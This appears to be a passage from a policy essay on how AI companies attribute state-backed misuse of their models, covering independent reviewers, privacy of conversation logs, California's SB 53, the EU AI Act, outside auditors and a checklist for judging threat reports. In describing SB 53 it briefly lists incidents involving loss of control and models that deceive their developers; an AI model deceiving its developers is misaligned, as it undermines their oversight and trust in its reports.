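Governments had little reason to give up the power to accuse. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, observed that more states began publicly naming alleged attackers in 2025. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) shows that experts meeting in Geneva this May were still discussing whether common standards of evidence were feasible. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* explains that the United Nations now has a permanent forum on cyber security but no real way to enforce the norms that states have agreed on.

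Money was another obstacle. Grindal and colleagues asked whether a country would finance an organisation that might expose that country's spies, and why security firms would contribute skills and data that they normally sell.

A body broad enough to seem neutral would also have been hard to keep together. RAND's examples of possible members included Microsoft and CrowdStrike from the United States, Huawei and ZTE from China, and Kaspersky from Russia. The US government has since blacklisted Huawei and banned sales of Kaspersky's software. In the R Street Institute's *Microsoft, Hewlett Foundation preparing to launch nonprofit that calls out cyberattacks*, former US official Paul Rosenzweig proposed judging such a group's neutrality by whether it would also expose the NSA.

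Kristen Eichensehr told the 2020 workshop that several separate accusers can be more credible than a single authority, because different audiences trust different organisations. She thought a new body should add to the present system without replacing it. Having several independent checkers seems the more realistic aim for AI companies too. A Chinese reader may never trust an American auditor, but might trust a Kimi customer whose saved requests matched Anthropic's logs.

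### Private conversations as evidence

AI companies' evidence would make some of an independent body's work easier. RAND's consortium would have needed each victim's cooperation, whereas an AI company may already hold the attackers' plans, instructions and drafts covering dozens of victims. Several reviewers could read the same file, separately decide what they think it proves, and compare their answers.

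Reviewers could judge whether an AI company had interpreted its records sensibly, but they could not easily replicate its findings from separate data. Investigators may find the same malware on several victims' computers, but a prompt usually exists only in the company's records and perhaps the user's. Reviewers would also have to trust that the company had not left out conversations that pointed to someone else.

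The second problem is privacy. The file may include victims' messages, stolen documents and the work of innocent customers who shared a reseller's account. Publishing it would often be indefensible, and privacy law may restrict even sharing it confidentially.

On balance, private conversations make a confidential review easier but a public one harder. A company could let a few approved reviewers read the material on its premises after staff remove personal details that don't affect the attribution. The reviewers should choose which related accounts to examine, including some that the investigators excluded. They could then publish a separate verdict on the operator, the employer and the sponsor.

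The company would have to preserve the file at the start, since a 12-month review would outlast ordinary 30-day logs. It could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the file when it closed the accounts. The fingerprint would reveal any later changes but could not prove that the file was complete to begin with.

### Reporting duties and outside auditors

No existing reporting duty fills this gap. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. But the threshold is very high. An incident qualifies if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The other qualifying incidents involve stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive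 their developers.

An ordinary espionage campaign would almost never qualify, and an influence operation would be even less likely to. The law also exempts the incident reports from California's public records act, so they would not help outsiders check an accusation.

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company might therefore have to report an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and possibly the surveillance of dissidents in Europe. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice accompanying the act report the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, but do not have to prove who was responsible.

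Auditors may come closer to being able to check a company's attribution. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, under the voluntary White House accord signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments Reuters described concern internal safety teams and controls, and do not specifically mention threat intelligence.

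The new standards could still cover attribution. An auditor could check whether investigators had followed written criteria for confidence levels, considered other explanations and kept business staff out of their decisions. The auditor should select cases at random, because a company that chose them could leave out those in which it had overstated the evidence. If a company published 40 accusations in a year and overstated the evidence in 8, an auditor who read 10 random cases would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 8, though the auditor would still have to recognise the problem.

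The scope of the audit matters as much as the sample, as the dispute over Imperial College's privacy audit of Clio showed. Auditors reviewing a company's controls could find every form complete without checking whether the evidence supported the accusation.

### A checklist for reading a threat report

The author selected and worded the items in this checklist. The last column shows which items adapt a published standard and which come only from comparing recent cases.

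| Question | What a good answer includes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company claim about the account, cluster, person, organisation and state? | A separate claim and confidence level for each | Adapted from Lin's levels of attribution |
| What evidence does it show or withhold? | Details that outsiders can test, and reasons for withholding the rest | Eichensehr's standard for governments, extended to companies |
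| Which alternatives did it consider? | Contractors, resellers, similar groups and planted evidence, where plausible | Adapted from ODNI's analytic standards |
| How much misuse did it find in total? | The number of confirmed operations and the share it published | Author's synthesis |
| What does it gain if people believe the finding? | A plain statement of its commercial and political interests | Author's synthesis |
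| Who else confirms the finding? | The exact claim confirmed, and any evidence the two sides shared | Author's synthesis |
| How does it correct mistakes? | Dated changes, sent to everyone who received the original | Author's synthesis |

Readers should not combine the answers into a score, because each question matters more for some claims than for others. For example, a company can be right about a particular server without publishing any totals, and it may have little to support its claim about a government even if it publishes excellent technical evidence.

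Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 provides good technical evidence, and Microsoft's findings strongly support its description of the method. The account is weaker on alternatives because it does not explain why Midnight Blizzard fits better than Forest Blizzard. It also omits that Anthropic had helped with Microsoft's investigation. The evidence for the hotel attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which Russian agency was behind them.
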